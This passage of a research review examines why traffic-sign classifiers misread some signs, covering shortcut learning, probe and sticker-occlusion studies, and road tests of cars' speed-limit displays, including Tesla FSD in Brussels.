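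The scores in the first three columns may be too high because photographs of the same physical sign may appear on both sides of the split. Zhao and colleagues kept each original photograph and its altered copies on the same side, but they describe no such rule for different photographs of one sign. Several of their sources, including the Russian and German ones, contain many images of each sign.

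The tests on new datasets avoid this problem. For each of nine national datasets, the researchers removed the dataset and all other images from the same region, retrained every network and tested it on what they had removed. For the tenth dataset, Mapillary, they removed only its images. CLIP did best on nine of the ten. Its accuracy ranged from 90.58% on Mapillary to 97.70% on Turkish signs, and was 94.44% on the Slovenian catalogue and 94.47% on the Russian one.

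These losses are much smaller than the 15 to 23 points lost in the pictogram study when the signs switched to an unfamiliar national design. The models in that study had learned one set of drawings, whereas the TS-1M networks had seen signs from many countries, including some that presumably looked like the missing ones. Unfamiliar roads still caused many errors. ConvNeXt scored 94.41% on the German benchmark without training on German signs, while Sielemann and colleagues reached 99.9% with the same type of network after training it on that benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the longer list of possible labels and from datasets that define their classes differently.

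Small signs are hard to detect partly because of the software. In 2016, Zhu and colleagues compared Fast R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, with a network they had designed for small objects.

| Sign size | Signs found by Fast R-CNN | Signs found by new network |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 pixels | 24% | 87% |
| 32 to 96 pixels | 74% | 94% |
| Over 96 pixels | 86% | 88% |

The first detector missed most small signs. The second found nearly all of them in the same photographs, and it was slightly worse on the largest signs than on medium ones. A sign class that usually appears small, perhaps because its signs stand beside cycle paths rather than roads, could therefore seem hard with one detector and ordinary with another.

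### Feature-space plots

Zhao and colleagues also drew maps of the networks' feature spaces. They describe ResNet50's clusters as scattered and overlapping, those of MAE and a standard vision transformer as overlapping even more, and CLIP's as the most distinct. The mapping method doesn't preserve within-class spread or between-class distance, so readers can't judge either directly from the maps.

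The method, t-SNE, reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. It estimates how likely each image is to be a neighbour of every other image, then arranges the points on a flat map to match those likelihoods as closely as it can. It adjusts what counts as near to how crowded each part of the original space is, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size, and the width of the gap between two clusters means little. The map can also change with a different random start or setting for the number of neighbours.

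Overlap on the maps tracks performance only loosely. The vision transformer had more overlap than ResNet50 but almost the same accuracy (92.44% versus 92.60%). MAE also had more overlap than ResNet50, but its average over classes was slightly higher. Clusters that overlap on a two-dimensional map may be well separated in a direction the map does not preserve.

A plot of all 454 classes is also poorly suited to questions about a few of them. To learn whether a cycle-track sign is close enough to a shared-path sign to be confused with it, researchers would have to measure the ratio of the distance between the two classes to their spread in the full feature space.

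### Vision-language models as sign readers

CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training brings each image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and pushes them away from those of other captions. To classify a sign, Zhao and colleagues added each of the 454 class names to the phrase "a photo of a" and picked the name whose numbers were closest to the image's. BLIP starts in a similar way, then compares the image more thoroughly with its 50 best candidates. LLaVA generates a name for the sign, which the researchers checked against the correct one.

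Without further training, none of these models identified signs accurately enough for use in a car. Given only the class names, CLIP was right 6.6% of the time, LLaVA 10.6% and BLIP 14.3%. Guessing would give 0.2%, so the models had learned something about signs. Descriptions of where each sign appears and what rule it expresses raised the best score to 17.5%. CLIP dates from 2021 and this version of LLaVA from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

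After training on TS-1M, all three models scored over 94%, but this depended on giving them the same kind of text in training and in use. When the researchers trained CLIP and LLaVA with class names alone and added the descriptions only during testing, CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 67.4% and LLaVA's from 94.1% to 83.7%. With the descriptions in training as well, CLIP reached 95.8% and LLaVA 97.0%, the highest accuracy in the study. A carmaker that improved the wording of its sign descriptions without retraining the model could therefore make the model much less accurate.

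The models that write text are also slow. On a powerful desktop graphics card, LLaVA processed only eight images a second, too few to keep up with a car's camera, while CLIP processed 294.

In the campus trial, CLIP chose the class of each sign and LLaVA wrote out the rule, using the image and a short description of the road. For the bicycle-lane sign, LLaVA correctly wrote that motor vehicles may not use the lane. It did less well when it confused the road description with the sign's meaning. One sign said, in Chinese and English, that parking was forbidden on campus roads, but LLaVA limited the ban to a zone "at the intersection". For a parking sign in a similar location, it wrote that parking "is permitted at the intersection". In both cases the class label was reasonable but the rule was wrong, so classification accuracy would not reveal the error.

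TSCLIP (2025), an earlier sign reader based on CLIP, was tested on a narrower range of signs. According to Zhao and colleagues, its benchmark merged more than 190,000 images from ten datasets into 46 classes that many countries share. These classes are suitable for testing whether a model can recognize foreign designs, but they leave out most regional signs and many of the fine distinctions between similar signs.

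### Rare classes as an explanation

Bicycle-lane signs might be hard to recognize simply because networks see few of them in training. Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on classes with fewer than 40 test images. Given how they split the data, these classes had fewer than about 180 training images each, which means that many of them were uncommon rather than extremely rare.

ResNet50 classified 83.81% of these rare-class images correctly, nearly nine percentage points below its accuracy on all images. This gap overstates the effect of rarity because a few very common classes dominate the overall figure. A fairer comparison uses accuracy averaged by class, for the rare classes and for all classes.

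| Network | Average of all classes | Average of rare classes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 86.33% | 83.73% | -2.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 90.86% | 87.05% | -3.8 |
| MAE | 87.00% | 76.81% | -10.2 |
| SimMIM | 89.35% | 85.53% | -3.8 |
| BLIP | 89.49% | 87.78% | -1.7 |
| LLaVA | 86.77% | 86.00% | -0.8 |
| CLIP | 90.84% | 92.95% | +2.1 |

Eighteen of the 19 networks did worse on rare classes than on average, usually by less than six points. CLIP, the exception, did better on them, so its weakest classes must include many that are not rare. One possible reason is that the common classes combine photographs from more countries, with more designs and less consistent labels.

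Zhao and colleagues suggest that text helps a model recognize rare signs. A network trained on few examples of shared-path signs could still benefit from what it has learned about the words "bicycle" and "pedestrian". CLIP's original training on captioned images may also have included some of these signs. The researchers acknowledge that the networks differ in architecture and earlier training as well as in their use of text.

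The Slovenian study also partly tests whether the number of training images is the main problem. Tabernik and Skočaj added about 30,000 artificial examples, made by distorting real training signs and pasting them into street scenes, so that every class had at least 200. The average AP, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, rose only from 95.2% to 95.5%. It should have risen noticeably if the number of images were the main problem. But 200 distorted copies of 15 photographs contain much less information than 200 photographs of different signs, so the rare classes may still have lacked variety.

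Zhu and colleagues also brought their rarer classes up to 1,000 training examples each by rotating, scaling and distorting the official drawing of the sign. This evens out the numbers, but copies of the official drawing have no dirt, fading or shadow. The pictogram study is still the best-balanced evidence, because its classes had equal numbers of images and some still had several times as many errors as others.

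Rarity therefore explains some of the differences between classes, but not all. To measure its effect on bicycle-lane signs, researchers could train a network on these signs and prohibition signs of similar size in the image, using equal numbers of physical signs from each class. They would need to repeat this with several random selections, because with 15 or 20 signs per class, a single unusual one could change the result. They should also keep the shared-path and pedestrian signs, which most resemble bicycle-lane signs, in the list of classes.

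## Which parts of a sign a classifier relies on

People learn the stop sign as a red octagon with a word on it, but a classifier may need only the octagon, the colour or the word to score that sign higher than every other class. Heatmaps from the pictogram study showed that models used only parts of a sign. A sign that looks simple to people can therefore be hard for a classifier that relies on a cue easily lost on the road.

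The cues that are enough to identify a sign depend on which other classes are in the list. In the German benchmark, all the blue discs show arrows. If researchers added a cycle-track sign, a network could recognise it as the blue disc without a thick arrow and never learn what a bicycle looks like. If they also added a shared-path sign, that cue would no longer be enough to identify the cycle track.

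### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules even when more complicated ones would also work, which is called *simplicity bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias is. They measured a cue's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using that cue alone. The boundary needs one piece if the cue is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the scale.

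One experiment used images that each combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training on 50,000 of these images, networks did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled among the test images. Shuffling the vehicles instead made no difference, so the networks had ignored them.

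The results for the German overtaking bans show that networks can learn to tell cars from lorries when the task requires it. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the digits were enough to tell the signs apart, so learning to distinguish the vehicles was unnecessary.

On artificial data, networks relied on a simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy instead of complex cues that allowed 100%. Their confidence scores stayed high even when several of the ignored cues contradicted the simple one. A high confidence score from a car's classifier therefore doesn't show that the whole sign fits the label.

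Researchers built these datasets to make one cue much simpler than the rest. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that early demonstrations used partly artificial images because researchers lacked a rigorous general definition of a feature. Their paper supplies one and establishes simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than those in cars.

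In the experiments in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), simple cues worked only for some groups of images, and the networks also used more complex cues. This is closer to how traffic signs work, since a red ring identifies a sign's group but not its class.

The amount of training data may also affect which cues a classifier uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network moves from a simple cue to a complex one when it has enough data for the gain in accuracy to justify the added complexity. If this applies to individual sign classes, a classifier would be especially likely to rely on simple cues for those with only 20 examples in the Slovenian catalogue. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes lead a network to learn complex but unreliable cues from the surroundings.

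### Shortcuts

*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) points out that a simple cue may be the best one available. The octagon of a stop sign is a good example. A *shortcut* is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but does not define them, so it can fail when conditions change.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position instead of their appearance. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers changed the positions.

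A network could have separated the training images by at least three features: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement can't show which of these a network has learned to use. The network in this experiment connected every pixel separately to its first layer. A convolutional network could not have learned to use position, because it applies the same filters everywhere. The available shortcuts therefore depend partly on the type of network.

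The German benchmark has a similar weakness as a test of what networks learn. Its training and test photographs come from the same drives, and each crop includes a margin around the sign. If, hypothetically, 120 km/h signs usually had open sky behind them and 30 km/h signs had houses, a network could use the background and still score well. Sielemann and colleagues found that their network relied more on the background as motion blur increased.

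### Texture and shape

Experiments on everyday objects showed that networks could rely on surface texture where people would use shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks classified as an elephant. Their 2020 review concluded that these networks depended strongly on texture and largely ignored overall shape.

Other work qualified this conclusion. Shah and colleagues describe a study by Hermann and colleagues that used images with controlled colours, shapes and textures. Training made networks rely more on cues that were useful for the task and already partly readable from an untrained network, and it could suppress unhelpful cues. A preference for texture therefore depends partly on the training images and labels. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* cites evidence that networks which rely on misleading cues may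 still have learned the proper ones, which researchers could recover by retraining only the last layer on suitable images.

The texture results don't transfer directly to traffic signs, because most of a sign is flat colour, with nothing like the fur that covers a photographed cat. The closest equivalent of texture may be a local detail, such as the open left side of a 3. A network that uses such details can identify the digit correctly without representing the whole sign.

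### Separating shape, colour and symbol

On real roads, the word "STOP" and the octagon nearly always appear together, so ordinary photographs can't show which one a network has learned. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) generated 7,227 images that freely combine outer shapes, colour schemes and symbols. Some show signs that don't exist, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow triangle with a 100 km/h limit.

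The researchers trained five kinds of network on the German benchmark. Then, without changing the networks, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a *probe*, to detect each shape, colour scheme or symbol from a network's internal numbers. If a probe succeeds, those numbers contain that information in an easily readable form.

They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall:

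F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect probe scores 1. The table gives the average for each kind of cue.

| Network | Colour | Outer shape | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| M3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The probes identified a sign's colour and outer shape almost perfectly from every network, but identified its symbol much less accurately. In all five networks, they did better on both overtaking bans than on the 30, 50 and 120 km/h limits. This agrees with the results of the German competition, where speed limits caused far more errors than overtaking bans.

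The gap between shapes and symbols is probably smaller than it looks, because each symbol is rare in this dataset, which lowers its F1. Suppose a symbol appears in 10 of 1,445 test images. A probe that finds it in eight of those 10 but also reports it in 1% of the others has an F1 of 0.50. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, a probe for a shape that appears in a fifth of the images has an F1 of 0.87.

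A probe also can't show whether a network uses the information it has kept. All five networks classified the ordinary benchmark signs reasonably well, with F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.99, and they couldn't have told the speed limits apart without some information about the digits. They may have learned "30" only as it appears inside a red ring, which would make the number hard to detect with a probe when it appears on a blue diamond.

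### A shortcut added to sign images

Dankworth and colleagues also deliberately created a shortcut by putting a coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels on the left side of each training image, with a different colour for each class. The square covered 0.6% of the image but identified the class perfectly. The next table shows F1 scores on the original signs, apparently without the squares.

| Network | Trained on normal images | Trained with squares | Trained with squares, then retrained |
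|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| M3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Four of the five networks did much worse after training with the squares, and the vision transformer failed on most signs. The fifth, M3, did no worse, so the effect of the shortcut depends on the network. The results don't show why M3 was different.

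The researchers altered the pixels of training images so that the network's answers broke rules such as "a red octagon with the word STOP is a stop sign". They then retrained each network on an equal mix of ordinary and altered images, which removed the damage. A standard method that only looks for pixel changes that cause a wrong label worked nearly as well, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on the rules about shape and colour.

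This is direct evidence that sign classifiers can rely on a shortcut, but a coloured square that always indicates the correct class is a much stronger cue than any on a real road. The result therefore doesn't show how often networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on shortcuts.

### Which areas are decisive

Researchers can test which parts of a sign a classifier relies on by covering them. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) trained 11 networks on the German benchmark and added ordinary-looking stickers to photographs of five classes of sign. They matched each sticker to the photograph's brightness, contrast and blur so that it wouldn't look artificial.

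Up to five stickers in random positions hardly affected accuracy. The researchers then searched for the most damaging positions by trying every sticker in 100 random places, keeping the most damaging placement and repeating the search for the next sticker. They printed some of the resulting designs, put them on real signs and filmed them from a car approaching from 50 m away. For comparison, they tested an adversarial patch, a vivid pattern designed to influence a network's output wherever it appears.

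| Sign | Accuracy, uncovered | Accuracy, decisive areas covered | Accuracy, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 97.9% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 99.4% |
| Give way | 100% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| No entry | 99.6% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The stickers covered about 18% of the sign and the adversarial patch about 24%, but the patch left the important parts visible and had almost no effect. The size of the covered area therefore mattered much less than its position.

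Bayzidi and colleagues attribute the result for the 30 km/h sign to the digit 3, the only part that distinguishes it from limits such as 20 and 80. Relying on the 3 isn't a shortcut, because it defines the sign, and a driver couldn't read the limit with it covered either. However, a driver would know that the number was missing, whereas the classifier still had to give a label.

The stickers apparently made the sign look like some other class, in addition to hiding the 3. This makes sense because the search kept the sticker positions that hurt recognition most. If the network had still recognised a speed limit and guessed among the eight on its list, it would have been right about 12% of the time, but it was right in only 0.7% of the images.

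The researchers attribute the stop sign's resistance to its word and its unique octagonal outline. The outline can't be the whole explanation, because the give-way sign also has a unique outline, a triangle pointing down, and accuracy on it fell to 2.6%. One possible reason is that its centre is normally empty, so stickers there can resemble a pictogram. A unique outline also wasn't enough for the overexposed priority-road sign in the German competition.

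The networks mostly agreed on which areas mattered. When the researchers chose positions using one network and tested them on all 11, average accuracy over the five classes fell to between 30% and 53%. Eight of the networks are variants of ResNet, which makes the agreement less impressive. The field test covered only two or three hand-picked networks per class, so it can't provide failure rates for cars.

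Stop signs resist stickers, but other changes can still make a classifier misread them. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) tested printed stop signs that had been deliberately altered. The share of images given the intended wrong label ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the network, its training data and the type of alteration.

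### One strong cue or several weaker ones

A single cue can be very reliable in blur and still leave a sign vulnerable. The distance-and-spread formula shows the trade-off for two classes. For example, one network might use a single strong cue with d/2s = 4, while another gives equal weight to two independent, weaker cues, each with d/2s = 2. The weaker cues combine like perpendicular distances, giving √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8, which is less than the single cue's 4.

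In the table, hiding a cue sets its average value halfway between the two classes' averages, and copying a cue sets it to the wrong class's average. Neither changes the spread.

| Condition | Error, one strong cue | Error, two weaker cues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Spread doubled by blur | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| One cue hidden | 50% | 7.9% |
| One cue copied from the other class | over 99.9% | 50% |

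The network classifies both clear and blurred images better with one strong cue than with two weaker ones, but it can only guess if the strong cue is lost. With two weaker cues, losing one does no more harm than doubling the spread. Adding a third cue of the same strength as those two would reduce the error caused by copying one cue from 50% to 12%.

The comparison depends on the single cue being much stronger than the others. The margin is the distance from the images to the boundary between the classes, and Shah and colleagues stress that a network which ignores useful cues has a smaller margin than one that combines them. Relying on one cue doesn't itself create a wide margin. A network that relies on a bold red ring may tolerate a lot of blur because the ring is bold, but one that also used the pictogram and colour would tolerate at least as much.

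The sticker tests show directly that accuracy on traffic signs can collapse when decisive areas are covered, and the coloured squares show that it can also collapse when an artificial cue disappears. The advantage in blur is only inferred from the formula and from optics, because none of these experiments measured a network's margin for each sign and compared it with the effect of blur. The prediction about copied cues is also untested here. A useful test would put the cue of one class on a sign of another, for example by printing a speed limit on an octagon, and record which label the network chose.

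When colour is the decisive cue, fading should have a similar effect to hiding part of the sign. The signs for a compulsory cycle track and a ban on cycles both show a bicycle in a circle, so a network could distinguish them by the blue background alone. It would then be more likely to confuse them when the blue faded, even if the bicycle remained clear. A network that also used the red ring's edge and the bicycle's white colour would still have other cues.

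### Adding an explicit shape check

Developers can add a cue themselves instead of relying on a network to learn several. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (Rezaei, 2026) describes a system that compares each detected sign with a stored black-and-white template. The work is based on a 2019 master's thesis and uses YOLOv2, a detector from that period.

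The system converts the image to pure black and white, cuts out the detected sign and resizes it to match the template for the class the detector assigned. It then calculates the average difference per pixel between the two, which ranges from 0 for identical images to 1 for images with black and white swapped. In the experiments, correctly classified signs scored below about 0.27 or above about 0.72, so the system flags the label as possibly wrong when the score falls between those values.

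| System | Mean average precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 68.0% | 0.661 s |
| Shape check during use | 71.3% | 0.671 s |
| Shape information during training only | 69.7% | 0.661 s |

The check raised the average by 3.3 percentage points and added 0.011 seconds per image. Using the shape information only in training gave about half the gain and added almost no computation during use, though training required more. All three versions were slow enough that a car at 60 km/h travels 11 m in the time they take to process one image.

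The test had only 300 images, 30 for each of ten classes, made by pasting benchmark signs into street photographs. Rezaei gives no results for individual classes, so it is unclear which signs improved. The check probably helps little with the hardest pairs. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 differ in only a small share of their pixels, so an 80 compared with the template for 30 could easily stay below the limit of 0.27. A stricter limit might catch that error, but it would also reject more correct classifications in poor images.

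The templates may have helped only because they include the pictogram as well as the outline, since the probes of Dankworth and colleagues suggest that networks already represent the outer shape well. A check for bicycle signs would need to focus on the part that differs from the nearest class, such as the pedestrian on a shared-path sign, and ignore the large areas the two signs share.

### Searching for weaknesses class by class

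In sticker tests, someone has to choose the type of damage in advance. Le Coz and colleagues instead used a generative model, a network that creates images, to search for changes that cause errors. They tested the method on handwritten digits, half clean and half with added blur and noise.

The model builds each image from a long list of numbers that control features such as stroke thickness, shape and noise. The researchers calculated how much a small change in each number lowered the classifier's score for the correct digit, then ranked the numbers by their average effect. Starting from an average example of a digit, they changed one influential number at a time until the classifier's probability for the right answer fell to 50%. The resulting image shows roughly how much the digit can change in that way before the classifier stops recognizing it reliably.

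In one example, three of the ten most influential numbers added noise, three distorted the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. Nobody had specified distortion or missing parts in advance. This is an advantage over tests with a fixed list of corruptions, although the search can only find changes the generative model can produce.

The weaknesses differed by class. A 4 failed when it became noisy or deformed, whereas a 3 failed by turning into an 8, a 1 or a 5. Accuracy also dropped faster for 3 and 9 than for 0 and 7 as the images moved away from typical, correctly classified examples. Le Coz and colleagues describe a 1 surviving noise better than a 3, but as an illustration rather than a separate measurement.

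The same search could compare a cycle-track sign with an overtaking ban. Researchers would train a generative model on both signs and the signs most similar to them, then record which changes cause an error and which wrong label results. If the classifier misread the cycle-track sign when its thin lines disappeared, the drawing would be the likely problem. Thickening the bicycle's lines would do little to help if the errors came from fading the blue or changing the background. The researchers would then have to reproduce those changes on photographs of real signs, because an error on a generated image may come from a flaw in the image.

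## Sign-reading errors in cars on the road

Testers driving a finished car usually see only the speed limit on its dashboard, which is the result of every step from detecting the sign to comparing it with a map. If that number is wrong, the classifier may have misread the sign, or it may have read it correctly and a later step introduced the error. Road tests are therefore good for measuring how often drivers get wrong information, but much worse for identifying which sign classes are hard to recognize.

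### Thatcham Research's test of three cars

In June 2026, the British vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research reported on the speed limit displays of an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5. The displays are part of the cars' intelligent speed assistance (ISA). ISA systems get the current limit from a camera, satellite navigation and map data, or a combination of these. Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů* reports that the test took three weeks and covered more than 7,200 km (about 4,500 miles).

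Thatcham calculated accuracy both as the share of the distance over which the car displayed the correct limit and as the share of speed limit changes, or "events", that the car got right. An event was an error if the car displayed the wrong limit or missed the change, but Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds. *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Hyde, 2026) gives the event score for the Tesla.

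| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event | Share of changes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 100% | 82.6% | About 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | About 1 in 10 |

The two scores differ so much because most wrong readings didn't last long. The BMW got 9.7% of the changes wrong but displayed the wrong limit over only 1.6% of the distance. If all stretches between changes were equally long, the BMW's average error would have lasted for about a sixth of a stretch, and the MG's for a third. The errors may also have been more common on short stretches.

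British roads probably raised the distance scores because, according to Auto.cz, smaller signs often repeat the limit along the road. A car that misses the first sign can read the limit from a repeat, which improves its distance score even though it still missed the change.

All three cars displayed limits that don't legally exist in the UK, including several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The low numbers appear on signs in car parks and on private sites, so the cameras may have read real signs that didn't apply to the road. The 100 mph readings are harder to explain this way and might come from a misread digit or a sticker on a lorry. Thatcham warns that such readings could make a car brake or accelerate sharply if its cruise control follows the displayed limit.

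*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) quotes Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, who wants cars to filter out any speed limit that a country doesn't use. This would remove the 100 mph readings, but not a reading of 50 instead of 30.

The only evidence about which signs were difficult comes from the Tesla, which had the most trouble with changeable LED signs and with inaccurate maps in rural areas. Many LED signs show light numbers on a dark background. Their lights may also flash too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure captures some of them while they are off. The published scores combine all speed limits and sign types, so they can't show whether, for example, the cars confused 30 with 80 more often than 40 with 70.

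Neither Autocar nor Awan reports how many speed limit changes the cars passed or any reply from the manufacturers. If each car had passed 200 changes, the event scores would have margins of error of about four to six percentage points. The MG would still be clearly worse than the BMW, but the Tesla's range would overlap both of theirs, so its place between them would be less certain.

### What the EU rules require

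The EU has required ISA in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Autocar and Awan write that the requirement also applies in the UK. But according to OKdiario's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it*, the British government only confirmed in July 2026 that it would go ahead with the requirement, and was still finalising the legislation and dates.

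*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the car to recognise every numerical sign showing the legal speed limit for its vehicle type and to determine the limit within two seconds of passing the sign. In two seconds, a car travels 28 m at 50 km/h and 67 m at 120 km/h. The regulation allows "direct visual observation of road signs or other effective methods", so the limit need not come from a camera.

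This duty applies in full only to signs that have the country's standard design, size and position, and no significant fading, bending, cracking or vandalism. A car can therefore meet the requirement even if it fails on many of the damaged signs that make recognition difficult in practice.

The regulation also covers "implicit" speed limit signs, which show either no number or a crossed-out number. It includes electronic signs like those that caused trouble for the Tesla in Britain, but excludes speed limits painted on the road. If the system has no limit to display, it must notify the driver. It may show an assumed limit, but only with a prominent question mark beside it.

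Approval also includes a road test. According to Autocar, the car must display the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance on a 250-mile (400 km) drive over a mixture of roads. The MG's 91.3% in Thatcham's test would have narrowly met that threshold.

A distance score can hide errors on short stretches of road where the limit changes often. In an extreme case, a 100 km route might have 90 km of motorway with one limit and 10 km of town streets with 20 changes. A car that read the motorway sign correctly but got every limit in town wrong would score 90% by distance and less than 5% by event. Thatcham wants regulators to add an event-based test for this reason. It has some commercial interest in the subject, since it uses its results in a vehicle rating for insurers, but that doesn't affect the argument.

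### Why cycle signs go largely unmeasured

Under the EU regulation, approval authorities assess intelligent speed assistance (ISA) against a list of the speed limit signs used in each member state. A car can pass the test without recognising signs that don't set a speed limit, such as an ordinary blue cycle-track disc, "no overtaking" or "no entry for cycles". The test therefore can't show whether bicycle-lane signs are harder to recognise than prohibition signs, since speed limits are the only prohibition signs it covers.

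The data that manufacturers must report afterwards don't fill this gap, because they don't identify misread signs. The European Commission asks for how much of the time or distance drivers have ISA switched on, how often they override the limits it displays, and how long they wait before switching it off. Frequent overriding could mean that the displayed limits are wrong or that drivers want to go faster.

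Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, has also concentrated on speed limits in its safety ratings. Autocar describes its test as a 60-mile drive on mixed roads, followed by tests of various limits on a track. Euro NCAP rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, so the rating evidently covers cars with very different event scores. Euro NCAP says the ZS Hybrid combines a map with its camera to handle fixed, variable and temporary limits. The organisation is now introducing drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, with sensors to record how each car responds to a variety of signs. Results for each sign class would be much more informative than another overall rating.

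General Motors describes its traffic-sign recognition as detecting only speed limit signs, whereas the systems from Mazda, Honda and Toyota recognise most kinds, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. A missed bicycle sign on a GM car wouldn't be a recognition error in the usual sense, since the system isn't designed to detect one.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in Brussels

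Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which displays the speed limit and can also steer, brake and change lanes. The driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. The group drove about 400 km, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* dates the tests from the afternoon of 20 July to the morning of 22 July 2026.

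Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*, published in September 2026, reports that FSD broke the speed limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region and averaged 44 km/h on those stretches. In 20 km/h residential zones, it drove too fast in 42% of cases. Citing the World Health Organization, the group adds that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

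Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the car displayed the wrong speed limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. In many cases, it first detected the "zone 30" sign and displayed the correct limit. A few seconds later, without passing another sign, it displayed 50 km/h and sped up.

In November, Woodard's article for American readers, *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (2026), listed misidentified road signs among the car's faults. In many of the 30 km/h zones, however, the car identified the sign correctly, so a better classifier would have made no difference. FSD may have replaced the reading with an outdated map entry or with 50 km/h, the usual limit in Belgian towns outside the Brussels region. The EU's ISA rules similarly allow a system that needs to know the region to use whichever limit is more common across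 the country instead.

The testers ruled out the car's settings as the cause by using FSD's standard driving mode and switching off the setting that lets it exceed the limit by a chosen amount. They also drove the same routes in a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign reader, which recognised every sign and always displayed 30 km/h, so the signs were readable, at least to that camera.

FSD also did badly on cycle streets, where Belgian law limits cars to 30 km/h and forbids them to overtake cyclists. It displayed the correct limit on none of the six in the test, according to Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. FSD repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the driver had to step in several times.

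The display results don't show that cycle signs are especially hard. FSD displayed the wrong limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. At the same error rate, it would have got all six cycle streets wrong 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

The attempts to overtake are stronger evidence of a problem specific to cycle streets, because they show that FSD didn't apply the special rule. But it is unclear whether the camera missed the sign, the classifier had no class for it, or the software recognised it but had no instruction about overtaking. The test also doesn't directly measure how well FSD reads bicycle-lane signs, which are different from cycle-street signs.

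The Straits Times reports that Tesla and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved FSD in Europe, did not respond to requests for comment. The Flemish transport ministry replied that FSD is a learning system and that the driver remains fully responsible. Earlier in September, Tesla published a study claiming that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. That claim is compatible with the Brussels results, since a car can match the traffic while driving 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

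Johanna.be is an advocacy group, and its test was small. But it also reports that FSD was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. Together with the illegal overtaking, this suggests that FSD detected the cyclists but didn't apply the rule that protects them.

### Official tests and investigations

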